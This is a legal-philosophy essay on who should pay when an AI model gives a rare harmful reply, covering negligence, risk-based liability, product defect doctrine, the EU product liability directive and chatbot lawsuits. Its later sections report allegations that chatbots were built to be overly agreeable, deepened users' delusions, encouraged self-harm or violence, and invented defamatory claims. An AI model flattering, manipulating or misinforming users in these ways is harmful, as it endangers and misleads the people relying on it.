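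Most drivers have often been as careless as Fortune without hurting anyone. Keating cites a 1970 US government study, which found that a "good" driver in Washington, D.C. (one with no accidents in the previous five years) made at least nine errors of different kinds in five minutes of driving. Waldron's complaint is that the damages seem unfairly large for the fault. A glance at a shop window does not seem to deserve bankruptcy, and it is hard to see why Fortune should pay nothing for the same glance. This complaint differs from the puzzle about blame, because someone could hold that Fate and Fortune are equally blameworthy and still think that Fate alone should pay Hurt.

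In practice, insurance removes much of this unfairness between drivers. *Liability Insurance, Moral Luck, and Auto Accidents* (Baker, 2008) reports that individual American drivers almost never pay their own money to settle an injury claim. Nearly everyone pays premiums, so lucky careless drivers help to pay for the accidents of unlucky ones. To remove the luck completely, insurance would have to cover the whole liability, and its price would have to depend on how dangerously someone drives, whether or not they have had an accident. Neither condition fully holds. A typical state required only $25,000 of cover per injured person, far less than the $5 million Hurt wanted.

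An insurer could do the same for A and B by charging each a premium based on its testing and traffic. If the insurer raised only A's premium after the accident, what they pay would again depend partly on luck.

Insurance for defendants does nothing about luck among victims, which Baker considers the harder problem. If Hurt had met a careful driver whose brakes failed without warning, he would have had the same injuries but no negligence claim. The customers of the small developer with no filter are in this position. Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann (2006), in *Accident Law for Egalitarians*, describe a view on which fairness separates burdens that people bring on themselves by informed choice from burdens that come from bad luck. On that view, these customers have a stronger complaint than Fate, because Fate chose to look at the shoes.

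### A wrong to a particular person

The traditional answer to Waldron starts from the relationship between Fate and Hurt. Corrective justice, an idea that goes back to Aristotle, concerns putting right what one person has done to another. Aristotle compared the judge to someone who evens up an unequally divided line by moving the excess from the longer part to the shorter. Stephen Perry (1992), in *The Moral Foundations of Tort Law*, explains that in the dominant modern version the injurer owes a duty specifically to the victim, who has a matching right against the injurer alone. Fortune has not done anything to Hurt, so corrective justice gives Hurt no claim against Fortune.

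The philosopher Jules Coleman once defended a different version, in which the victim is entitled to compensation for a wrongful loss but the duty to provide it falls on society generally. That would allow victims to be paid from a fund to which Fortune contributed. Perry thinks Coleman's theory is really about how to distribute losses, and that such a theory may be worth having but leaves out the tie between injurer and victim.

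Goldberg and Zipursky (2007), in *Tort Law and Moral Luck*, use this tie to answer Waldron. They argue that tort law must be sensitive to "causal luck", meaning luck in whether carelessness does damage, because tort law exists to let people seek redress from those who wronged them. The court's job is to respond to Hurt's complaint against Fate, and no one has such a complaint against Fortune. Giving the two drivers different marks would be arbitrary if the court's job were to grade them.

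This explains why Hurt may sue Fate and not Fortune. It does not show that a society should handle accidents by letting victims sue individuals, a practice Waldron doubts. Critics also say that the theory suits an earlier age. *In Defense of a Liberal Justice Theory of Torts* describes their argument that most defendants are now large organizations, and that those at fault often pass the cost to insurers. A and B fit that description. Still, A's customer can point to a particular company, reply and injury, so their relationship is as direct as the one between Fate and Hurt.

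The most famous statement of the relational view is Judge Cardozo's opinion in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928). A railroad attendant carelessly jostled a man boarding a train, and the man dropped a package that turned out to contain explosives. The blast knocked some scales at the far end of the station onto Helen Palsgraf. Cardozo held that Palsgraf could sue only "for a wrong personal to her". The railroad could not have foreseen any danger to her, so it had not wronged her, however careless it had been towards the man with the package.

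Ramakrishnan (2026), in *What Is a Tort?*, thinks this picture mistakes the purpose of tort law. A duty of care depends on the evidence available to the person who has it, while a right against injury depends on facts about the person it protects, whether or not anyone else could have known them. Ramakrishnan argues that much of tort liability rests on moral responsibility for infringing such a right, which he calls causing "unjust damage", and that a defendant can owe compensation without having mistreated the claimant. The Italian civil code expresses this idea more openly than the common law does, by requiring anyone who intentionally or negligently causes unjust damage to pay for it.

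This may be the clearest explanation of why negligence law combines two standards. Courts judge fault by the evidence a developer had, meaning the output distribution as far as the developer could have known it. They use what happened, meaning the output actually produced, to judge whether the developer infringed someone's right against injury. A's customer can show both fault and an infringed right, but B's customers can show only fault because nobody injured them. The explanation depends on which rights people have, though. If they also have a right not to be put in danger by others, B infringed that right as much as A did.

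### Paying for the risk itself

Schroeder (1990), in *Corrective Justice and Liability for Increasing Risks*, argued that liability should depend on the risk a person creates. He thought it unfair to judge people by information they did not have when they decided, and he favored having those who increase risks pay into a pool that compensates the injured. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, give a simple version. Ten people drive, and each imposes a 5% risk of a $200 injury on each of the other nine. Each driver owes $10 for each person they put at risk, and the money goes to whoever gets hurt. The 90 payments total $900, which equals the cost of the expected 4.5 injuries.

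David McCarthy also grounds liability in risk, but his theory does not need a pool. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), he claims that each of us has a right that others not impose risks of harm on us. One objection is that driving to work or turning on a gas stove would then violate everybody's rights. McCarthy replies that infringing a right can be permissible if the resulting good is large enough compared with the burden. For example, if someone urgently needs a little of your medicine to save their life while you are on vacation, they may take it, but they owe you compensation afterwards. Small risks need only a small benefit to justify them, and the required benefit grows with the risk.

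If imposing a risk infringes a right, it should also create a duty to compensate. Yet people almost never pay for risks that cause no harm. McCarthy addresses this by comparing two rules. Under the Direct Payment Rule, someone who imposes a one-in-ten risk of a $100 loss pays $10 immediately. Under the Natural Lottery Rule, they pay the full $100 if the loss occurs and nothing otherwise. McCarthy argues that the second rule also compensates fully for the risk, because it guarantees that the person at risk, who either suffers no loss or receives the full $100, ends up no worse off.

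Under the Direct Payment Rule, A and B would each pay 10 cents a reply, or $200,000 over two million replies. Under the Natural Lottery Rule, A pays its customer $1 million and B pays nothing, although both had given their customers the same guarantee. McCarthy's theory can therefore justify a law that finds both developers at fault but makes only A pay, without supposing that A's conduct was worse than B's.

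McCarthy prefers the Natural Lottery Rule for most risks because it is cheaper to run. Paying directly for a one-in-10,000 risk would require 10,000 times as many payments in the long run. Someone would also have to know who had endangered whom, and by how much, while under the Natural Lottery Rule a court needs to know only who has hurt whom. David Lewis's lottery for punishment has the same practical advantage.

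But the guarantee works only if the developer can afford to honor it. If A has only $300,000, its customer recovers at most that much of a $1 million loss, and the promise never fully compensated any of A's users for the risk. B's users would have been just as poorly protected, although they would never find out. Money also can't make up for some injuries. In an example of McCarthy's that Handfield and Pisciotta discuss, scientists accidentally expose a hospital visitor, Jones, to radiation, which slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer. Paying her once she is dying would be poor compensation, but paying her now could be enough to make the small risk acceptable to her. A developer whose system might give a fatal dose is in the same position as the scientists.

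Arthur Ripstein objects that a theory based on risk cannot explain why liability depends on carelessness, or why damages equal the victim's loss. Handfield and Pisciotta have good replies to both points. To match breach of duty, they define imposing a risk so that only careless conduct counts, although they concede that this is something of a legal fiction because careful conduct is risky too. The Natural Lottery Rule sets damages equal to the actual loss because that is the amount guaranteed. They do not answer Ripstein's broader complaint that it is unprincipled to give negligence a basis for liability that no other area of law uses.

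McCarthy's theory also does not remove the unfairness that troubled Waldron, because Fate still pays $5 million and Fortune pays nothing. Under the theory, both men took on the same duty when they looked away, and it happened to cost Fate more.

### Does a risk that comes to nothing wrong anyone?

In a later essay, Stephen Perry argued that risk is not a form of harm. Suppose someone points a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at another person and pulls the trigger, but the gun does not fire. We say the victim faced a one-in-six risk, but if the position of the cylinder had already settled the result, that pull had no chance of hurting anyone. The one-in-six figure comes from grouping that pull with others, and a better-informed observer would group it differently. Whether someone has been harmed should not depend on how much observers know.

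The probability that a language model gives a harmful reply depends on the information used to calculate it. Across all of B's traffic, the chance is 1 in 10 million. For a customer whose question about a medicine was unluckily worded, it might have been 1 in 1,000. Software usually produces its "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value, so for someone who knew that value and the state of the servers, the chance was either 0 or 1. Each figure is correct for the information it uses, but it would be strange if a customer's injury grew or vanished depending on which figure we used.

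Handfield and Pisciotta accept that risk is not a harm, but say that McCarthy's theory requires only that imposing a risk be a wrong. They measure the risk by the probability that a reasonable person would have calculated from the evidence available at the time. This measure suits a developer, which has to decide whether to release a model before it knows who will use it or what they will type. A developer that made a grossly careless estimate would still be liable, because it would be judged by the probability it should have calculated.

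Other philosophers hold that risk is itself a harm. Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, distinguishes the harm of being at risk from the harm that may result. According to the student law journal Lex Loci (2013), Finkelstein replies that Perry's argument matters only if harmful outcomes are the only harms that deserve compensation. For John Oberdiek, the harm is a loss of autonomy. A trap hidden on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even from someone who never steps in it. B's customers likewise lost the option of safely asking about a medicine, though this is a small loss for those who did not want to ask. And if risk were a separate harm for which developers had to pay, A would pay twice for the same danger, owing 10 cents for every reply as well as $1 million to its injured customer.

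The claim that B wronged its customers without harming them is easier to defend. *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* mentions two accounts of wronging that would allow this. On one, you wrong people when you violate their rights by conduct you cannot justify or excuse. On the other, you wrong them when you fail to treat them as people to whom you owe a justification. If B skipped a cheap test because nobody was likely to notice, it wronged its customers in this second sense, whether or not any of them got hurt.

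The probability of harm may not be all that matters. McCarthy considers a Sunday drive that imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on a man who lives near the road. Most people find the drive acceptable, but not a game of Russian roulette played on the man with a million-chamber gun, even if it gives the driver the same pleasure. McCarthy suggests that the agent's intention explains the difference. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, instead distinguishes risk based on how probable an outcome is from risk based on how normal it would be. Roughly, an outcome is abnormal if it would call for some special explanation. A crash on a quiet road calls for one, such as a burst tire, whereas a gun that fires when the loaded chamber comes up does not. A language model that samples its replies resembles the gun, because nothing has malfunctioned when it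 draws an unlikely harmful token. That could make the developer's risk harder to justify than a driver's risk of the same size, although the developer, like the driver, has a purpose other than endangering people.

Even if B wronged its customers, the law might have good reasons to give them no money. Scheuerman (2012), in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, argues that risk alone does not set back anyone's interests, and that neither utilitarian nor justice-based theories support making people pay for it. Goldberg and Zipursky (2002), in *Unrealized Torts*, note that tort law has nothing like the crime of attempt, and think this makes sense if its purpose is redress. Paying the customers would also be impractical, because two million claims for 10 cents each would cost far more to process than they were worth.

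Adar and Perry would nevertheless abolish the harm requirement. They argue that it is contradictory to treat careless conduct as a breach of duty but deny a remedy to the person who was owed that duty, and that it makes little sense to wait for an injury if the aim is to prevent one. They propose remedies including damages based on risk and injunctions. An injunction seems the better remedy for B's customers, because a single court order to run the missing test would protect all of them without requiring the court to put a price on each person's risk.

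American law may be moving slightly in this direction. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, has proposed letting people without a present injury recover the cost of medical monitoring if a defendant exposed them to a significantly increased risk of a particular serious illness. Schwartz and Appel (2024), in *Tort Law's Present Injury Requirement*, question whether courts should follow the proposal, while Geistfeld (2024) argues that a properly defined monitoring claim respects the reasons for requiring physical harm. Under such a rule, a customer who took the wrong dose of a drug that can damage the liver years later might recover the cost of regular tests. Customers who never received a bad reply would still have no claim.

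### When courts award damages by probability

Courts already use probabilities to set damages in some cases where the claimant has an injury but cannot prove who or what caused it. Normally a claimant must show that the defendant's carelessness more likely than not caused the harm. Handfield and Pisciotta describe a company that carelessly exposes people to a chemical that raises their chance of cancer from 10% to 15%. The company has probably caused a third of the cancers in the group. But each patient can show only a one-in-three chance that the company caused their cancer, so every claim fails under this rule.

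A developer's customers could easily face the same problem. If the missing precaution was a filter that checks finished replies, an expert can run the filter on the harmful reply and see whether it blocks that reply. If the missing precaution was extra safety training, the expert can't run a similar test, because training would have changed how likely the model was to give each possible reply. The expert can say only that training would have made a harmful reply less likely.

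The developer with a billion replies a year produces 1,000 harmful ones. If training would have halved the failure probability, the developer's carelessness caused about 500 injuries. But no customer can show that it more likely than not caused theirs, so the developer pays nothing. If training would have prevented 60% of the harm, all 1,000 customers can show this, and the developer pays for 1,000 injuries although its carelessness caused about 600. A small change in the estimate, from 50% to 60%, raises damages from nothing to $10 million, and neither amount matches the harm the carelessness caused.

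The doctrine of loss of chance avoids this jump. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a Massachusetts doctor negligently failed to diagnose a patient's stomach cancer, and the patient died. The jury found that the patient had a 37.5% chance of survival at the time of the negligence. It valued the death at $875,000 and awarded 37.5% of that, $328,125, for the lost chance. The state's highest court upheld the award. In the English case of *Hotson* (1987), the lower courts had awarded a boy a quarter of his full damages because a hospital's delay had deprived him of a one-in-four chance of avoiding a permanent hip injury. The House of Lords overturned the award, finding that his fall had probably made the injury inevitable.

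If courts applied the doctrine to the developer that could have halved the risk through training, each of its 1,000 injured customers would receive half of their $10,000 loss. The $5 million total would match the harm the developer's carelessness caused. But the Massachusetts court limited its ruling to medical malpractice, so this would be a new use of the doctrine.

Ripstein argues that these awards compensate the victim for losing something real, a chance whose value happens to be expressed as a probability, and not for being exposed to a risk. Handfield and Pisciotta see no difference between the two. If you burn my lottery ticket, I lose a chance of winning, but you could equally say that you exposed me to a risk of not winning. They seem right that both descriptions fit the same event. But the courts in these cases awarded money only after a patient had died or claimed a lasting injury,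 so the awards do not show that judges will compensate a lost chance by itself.

In other cases, it is unclear who caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court held each hunter liable unless he could prove the pellet was not his.

The same court went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug that many companies sold to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell said it had given her a tumor many years later. She could not tell which company had made the pills. The court held that if she sued manufacturers with a substantial share of the market, each would have to pay a share of her damages equal to its share of sales, unless it could prove that it had not made the drug her mother took. Under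 this rule, called market-share liability, a company with 10% of sales pays about 10% of the damages over many such cases. That is roughly the harm it caused, although it may pay people its own pills did not harm.

Ripstein points out that the court in *Sindell* kept the causation requirement but shifted the burden of proof from an innocent victim to companies accused of carelessness. Handfield and Pisciotta agree that this is the better reading of the law, but note that shifting the burden cannot help someone like Jones, who does not yet know whether she will become ill.

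Market share worked as a measure of risk in *Sindell* because the companies sold essentially the same drug. AI systems differ in their failure probabilities, so a court that divided damages by traffic would charge a careful developer too much and a careless one too little. The court would instead have to weight each company's replies by its failure probability. That complication doesn't arise with A and B because their systems are identical. Suppose their injured customer had put the same question to both systems and no one had recorded which system gave which answer. If both developers had been careless, a court that followed *Sindell* could make each pay $500,000, and B would then pay for a reply its system never gave.

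## Is a harmful output a faulty unit or a faulty design?

The customer who took the wrong dose could sue over A's product instead of A's conduct. American courts apply two standards in product liability, the part of tort law that covers injuries from defective goods. If a single unit comes out wrong, the maker pays even if it ran its factory with great care. When the design makes every unit dangerous, the maker pays only if the danger was unreasonable. A harmful reply could fall under either standard, and the court's choice may decide whether a careful developer owes its injured customer anything.

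### Two kinds of defect

The American Law Institute set out both standards in section 2 of its 1998 Restatement (Third) of Torts. CALI's casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints the text. A product has a manufacturing defect when it "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised" in preparing and marketing it. It has a design defect when the seller could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A similar test covers missing instructions and warnings.

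Care is no defence to a claim that a unit was faulty. The test for a faulty design is much closer to negligence, because courts usually weigh the danger against the cost of removing it, as Learned Hand did in the barge case United States v. Carroll Towing.

The best-known argument for making a company answer for a single bad unit comes from a California Supreme Court case, *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944). Gladys Escola, a waitress, was putting bottles of Coca-Cola into a refrigerator when the fourth exploded in her hand, severing nerves and muscles. She could not say what the bottling company had done wrong. The majority still upheld a jury's award to her for negligence, relying on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident that would not ordinarily happen without it.

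An engineer had testified that the bottles' manufacturer tested about one in every 600 by holding it for a minute at 450 pounds per square inch, more than nine times the normal pressure. He called the tests "pretty near" infallible. This did not help the bottling company, because if reasonable tests could find the flaws, a flawed bottle suggested that somebody had been careless.

Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but thought the court should openly impose liability without negligence. He argued that a manufacturer can insure against such injuries and spread the cost among its customers, whereas one injury may ruin the person who suffers it. (A later book chapter, *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co*, reports that Escola received $42.60 in workers' compensation, less than her medical bills and lost wages.) Traynor wrote that however haphazardly injuries occur, "the risk of their occurrence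 is a constant risk and a general one".

Traynor justified liability for an exploding bottle by pointing to the steady rate at which such accidents happen. Most American states later adopted strict liability for defective products, following a 1965 Restatement.

### Is the reply a bad bottle?

The reply from A's model resembles Escola's bottle in some ways. A did not intend the model to recommend a dangerous dose, and nearly all of its other replies were harmless. The customer had no practical way to inspect the model before relying on it.

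A dangerous reply can be a departure from a model's design even if the model always had some chance of producing it. A company that fills millions of bottles can expect a few bad ones, and can sometimes estimate how many, yet courts still treat an exploding bottle as a departure from its design. A developer therefore cannot turn a manufacturing defect into a design choice merely by showing that it expected some failures.

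The comparison is weaker when we consider what A sold. Under the Restatement, a product must be defective at the time of sale or distribution, and the court in *Escola* inferred that the bottle was already defective when it left the bottling company. A's customer used the same software as everybody else, with the same weights (the numbers, set in training, that a model uses to compute its token probabilities), so comparing customers' copies would not have revealed a bad one. To find a faulty unit, a court would have to treat each reply as a separate product that A delivers when its model writes it.

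A court would also have to decide what the reply departed from. In *Ford v. Ledesma* (2007), which CALI's chapter includes, a nearly new pickup truck hit two parked cars and its rear axle assembly came apart. The driver and Ford disagreed about whether the axle damage caused the crash or resulted from it. A jury found a manufacturing defect and awarded $215,380. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not asked the jury whether the truck deviated from its "specifications or planned output". The court said a malfunction alone does not generally prove a defect.

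If A's specification consists of the weights and the rule for drawing tokens, the software met it, since the rule is meant to produce an unlikely token occasionally. If the specification is a written policy that the model must never recommend a dangerous dose, the reply violated it. But relying on written policies would encourage developers to keep them vague, since a company with strict rules for its model would face more claims than one that promised nothing. A court could instead ask what any sensible developer would want its model to do. It would then be setting the safety standard itself, without considering whether anyone could have met it at a reasonable cost.

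Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, agrees that the distinction does not fit AI neatly, but argues for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Suppose A and B had both trained on a medical dataset with misplaced decimal points. Their customers would then resemble people who bought bottles from a contaminated batch, and A's customer would not have to propose a better design. This seems right for corrupted data, which differs from what the developer meant to use. It helps less if the customer got a bad reply through ordinary random sampling from a model trained on good data.

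Under existing American doctrine, a rare harmful reply fits better as a design defect than as a manufacturing defect. But Traynor's reasons for strict liability apply to A at least as well as to a bottling company, because A can insure itself, spread the cost over two million replies and use the accident to improve its system. Someone could therefore accept that the reply is not a manufacturing defect and still think the law should treat it like one.

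### What each classification costs A and B

Suppose the customer's loss is again $1 million, and that any safeguard the developers left out would have stopped the reply.

| Classification | If no reasonable safeguard was missing | If both developers left out a reasonable safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | A pays $1 million; B pays nothing | A pays $1 million; B pays nothing |
| Design defect | Neither pays | A pays $1 million; B pays nothing, although its design is also defective |

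If the harmful output is treated as a faulty unit, A pays for what its system happened to produce, and nobody has to judge how A tested it. If the output is treated as evidence of a faulty design, a court judges the whole system, and any verdict on A's design should also apply to B's identical design. B still pays nothing, as in negligence, because it injured nobody.

The two rules can lead developers to take the same precautions. Before release, each developer expected 0.2 harmful replies and a loss of $200,000. Suppose a filter would halve the risk, preventing $100,000 of expected loss. If the filter costs $50,000, a developer under the manufacturing rule, who must pay for every harmful reply, can expect to save money by buying it. A developer under the design rule also has good reason to buy it, because a court could find the system defective without it. If the filter costs $300,000, neither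 rule gives the developers much reason to buy it. The injured customer then receives $1 million under the manufacturing rule and nothing under the design rule.

Under the manufacturing rule, as in Lewis's lottery, courts do not need to measure *p*. But the rule might lead a developer to withdraw a useful medical assistant whose benefits go mostly to its users, because the developer would bear all the losses and could not charge enough to cover them.

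Some American courts use a different test for design defects, under which a product must be as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that this was once the main test, but that about half of the states have since eliminated or restricted it in favour of weighing risks against benefits. Critics call the consumer-expectations test vague, and A's case shows why. One juror might judge the reply, and think that nobody expects a medical answer to be potentially lethal. Another might judge the system, and think that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes and that one in 10 million is better than most people would guess.

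### Europe's single test

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends the European Union's test for defective products to software. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The same test covers single units and whole designs. A developer cannot exclude its liability by contract.

The new Directive replaces one from 1985. *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022) explains that lawyers read the old Directive as covering tangible goods, and mentions the view that it was really based on fault, because producers were liable only if the product was defective. The new Directive could be seen the same way, depending on what people are entitled to expect. If they are entitled to expect that no reply will poison them, A is liable however careful it was, but if they are entitled only to a system that rarely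 gives such replies, A's liability comes close to depending on whether it was careful enough.

Both sides could cite the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). Under one recital, a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". This would help A's customer, although the passage is mainly about products that learn after release. Under another, information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the contents of an e-book. A could argue that the dose was information, no different from a misprint in an electronic medical guide. The customer could reply that A's software produced the dose while running, and that no author wrote it. The recitals treat AI systems as products partly because software can cause damage when it runs.

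A's customer must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive allows several shortcuts. A court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence after the customer has presented a plausible claim;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

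Once the customer has established a defect, the court must also presume that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the customer needs to show only that the product was probably defective or that the defect probably caused the damage. The recitals list machine learning as a possible source of such difficulty, and the customer does not have to explain how the AI system works. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

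The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. If a court treated the dangerous dose as an obvious malfunction too, A's customer could begin with the reply alone. A would then have to prove, from its system's output distribution, that the system was as safe as the public was entitled to expect. This seems fair, because A has the test results.

Warning users that the model can make mistakes would not make A's system safe if it were otherwise defective. A developer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. This defence looks weak for A, since anyone who understands sampling knows that it can produce a bad reply. But A might argue that no known method could have found this particular weakness.

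B would owe nothing, because the Directive compensates people only for damage such as injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or the loss of property or personal data. However, the recitals would let a court find a product defective without examining it if another from the same production series had already proved defective. That passage was written for products such as life-sustaining medical devices. For software, it would at least support treating a proven design flaw in one customer's copy as a flaw in every identical copy.

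The Directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. An older model could come under it later, because the recitals treat a product as newly supplied if its maker substantially modifies it, including through a software update. Member states have until 9 December to write the rules into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Germany's parliament passed its version on 8 October. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). A customer generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so Austrians may have to rely on older law for a while.

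The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in cases that product liability does not cover, but withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps this left with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Lawmakers disagree about whether to revive such rules. One Green member said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

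A's customer might win in Berlin without proving carelessness but lose in London. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a legal statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concludes that strict product liability is probably relevant only when AI is part of a physical product. For negligent misstatements by a chatbot, the taskforce suggests looking at careless decisions in design, testing and deployment, not at the output itself.

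### American suits over chatbot design

American plaintiffs have mostly blamed the chatbot's design. The leading case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. She complained, among other things, that the app failed to verify users' ages and used characters that seemed human.

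In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Those claims could proceed even though they involved harmful conversations, because Garcia alleged that design defects had made the conversations possible. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The ruling decided only whether the suit could continue, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

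Garcia's approach suits a danger that appears in many conversations. An app that doesn't check ages lets children in every day, and a plaintiff can propose an age check as the alternative design. A's customer has only one bad reply from a system that fails one time in 10 million, and would have to identify a safeguard that A should have added.

Later plaintiffs have made similar claims against OpenAI. A California man with bipolar disorder alleges that a lack of safeguards led ChatGPT to deepen his delusions and encourage him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. A woman alleges in another suit that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. The company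 says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

That argument is stronger against a claim that OpenAI should have warned someone about this particular user than against a claim about design. A developer can rarely predict which user will turn violent, but it may well foresee that a few of its many users will, and it can decide in advance how its model should respond to them.

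On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in state courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. They also say ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage people to hurt themselves or others.

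Although these allegations are about design, the states rely on consumer protection laws and accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks. They therefore do not have to fit their case into the Restatement's categories. Besides damages and civil penalties, they want courts to order OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works. Such an order would alter the output distribution for every user, including those who never received a harmful reply. A state could seek the same order against B if B had made the same misleading claims.

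OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Imperfection would not excuse a manufacturing defect, because the maker of a bottle that explodes is liable even if it took all possible care. OpenAI's response partly answers a claim of defective design, but the company would also have to rebut any evidence that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. The response hardly addresses the charge of misleading consumers, which depends on what OpenAI knew about ChatGPT's failures and what it told the public.

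## How have courts ruled on claims about a single AI output?

Most of the suits over chatbot design concern a pattern across many conversations, but someone whom a chatbot has falsely accused of a crime may have only a reply or two to show a court. The judge must then decide whether to examine the reply itself or the care the developer took with the system. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the leading American decision, the judge considered both the company's precautions and how one reader had understood the reply. German judges have mostly asked whether a statement was false and whether it counted as the company's own.

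### One reader, who did not believe it

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT made up a claim that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and on 19 May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court on the three separate grounds for its ruling.

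One ground was that the reply had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it for fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and had seen OpenAI's warnings about it. According to *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a memo by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, ChatGPT had also warned that it could not open the document Riehl wanted summarized. Riehl worked out within about 90 minutes that the accusation was untrue.

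The court also found no fault. A public figure who sues for defamation must show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The court treated Walters as a public figure but held that he had not shown even negligence. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he did not rebut testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce such errors.

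The court's remaining ground was damages. Walters conceded under questioning that the reply had done him no actual harm. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. The court also could not presume harm, because the subject was a matter of public concern and he had not proved actual malice.

On negligence, Walters mainly argued that OpenAI had released ChatGPT knowing it would produce false statements. The court replied that this would make a developer liable for any mistaken output "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors", which is strict liability. A developer is therefore not careless just because its system might make errors. Learned Hand's formula leads to the same conclusion, and Walters did not identify any precaution worth its cost.

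The court seems right about negligence, but its reasoning does not show that strict liability for AI outputs would be unworkable. Bottling companies stay in business although they must pay for every bottle that explodes. American judges have less freedom to impose it in defamation cases, because the US Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that states may not hold publishers liable without fault for defaming private individuals. The customer who took a dangerous dose on the advice of developer A's model would be suing over a physical injury, and *Walters* has little bearing on such a claim.

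It was also an unusually weak case. Riehl was the only person known to have read the reply, and he sat on the board of the foundation Walters worked for as a spokesman. According to Eric Goldman's blog, the ruling offers only limited guidance, and a company as big as OpenAI largely sets the industry standard that a court would judge it by. A similar claimant would probably struggle in England too, according to Inforrm, a British media law blog, because the Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to reputation.

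Another problem with relying on evidence of effort is that it shows a developer took care, but not how often its model still invents accusations. One company could spend heavily on reducing errors and still release a model that makes many, while a competitor could spend little and reach a much lower error rate by building on someone else's work.

### Grok's post and the clinic's chatbot

On 6 August 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, replied to a user on X with a list of German organizations that supposedly depended heavily on public money. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, with the claim that a high share of its funding came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving state money, directly or indirectly. On 23 September Hamburg's regional court ordered xAI not to repeat the claim (LG Hamburg, 2025).

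The judges held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on Grok's account, and that it made no difference that an AI had written the post. They also thought users would find Grok especially credible because it described its statements as based on facts. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* explains that xAI had the burden of proving the claim true and made no submission on the point. The judges did not consider how often Grok made such mistakes or what xAI had done to prevent them.

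Grok's reply was a public post that was still online when the court ruled, so xAI could take it down, as a newspaper can take down an article. Most chatbot replies are private, and the company cannot take back one that a user has already read.

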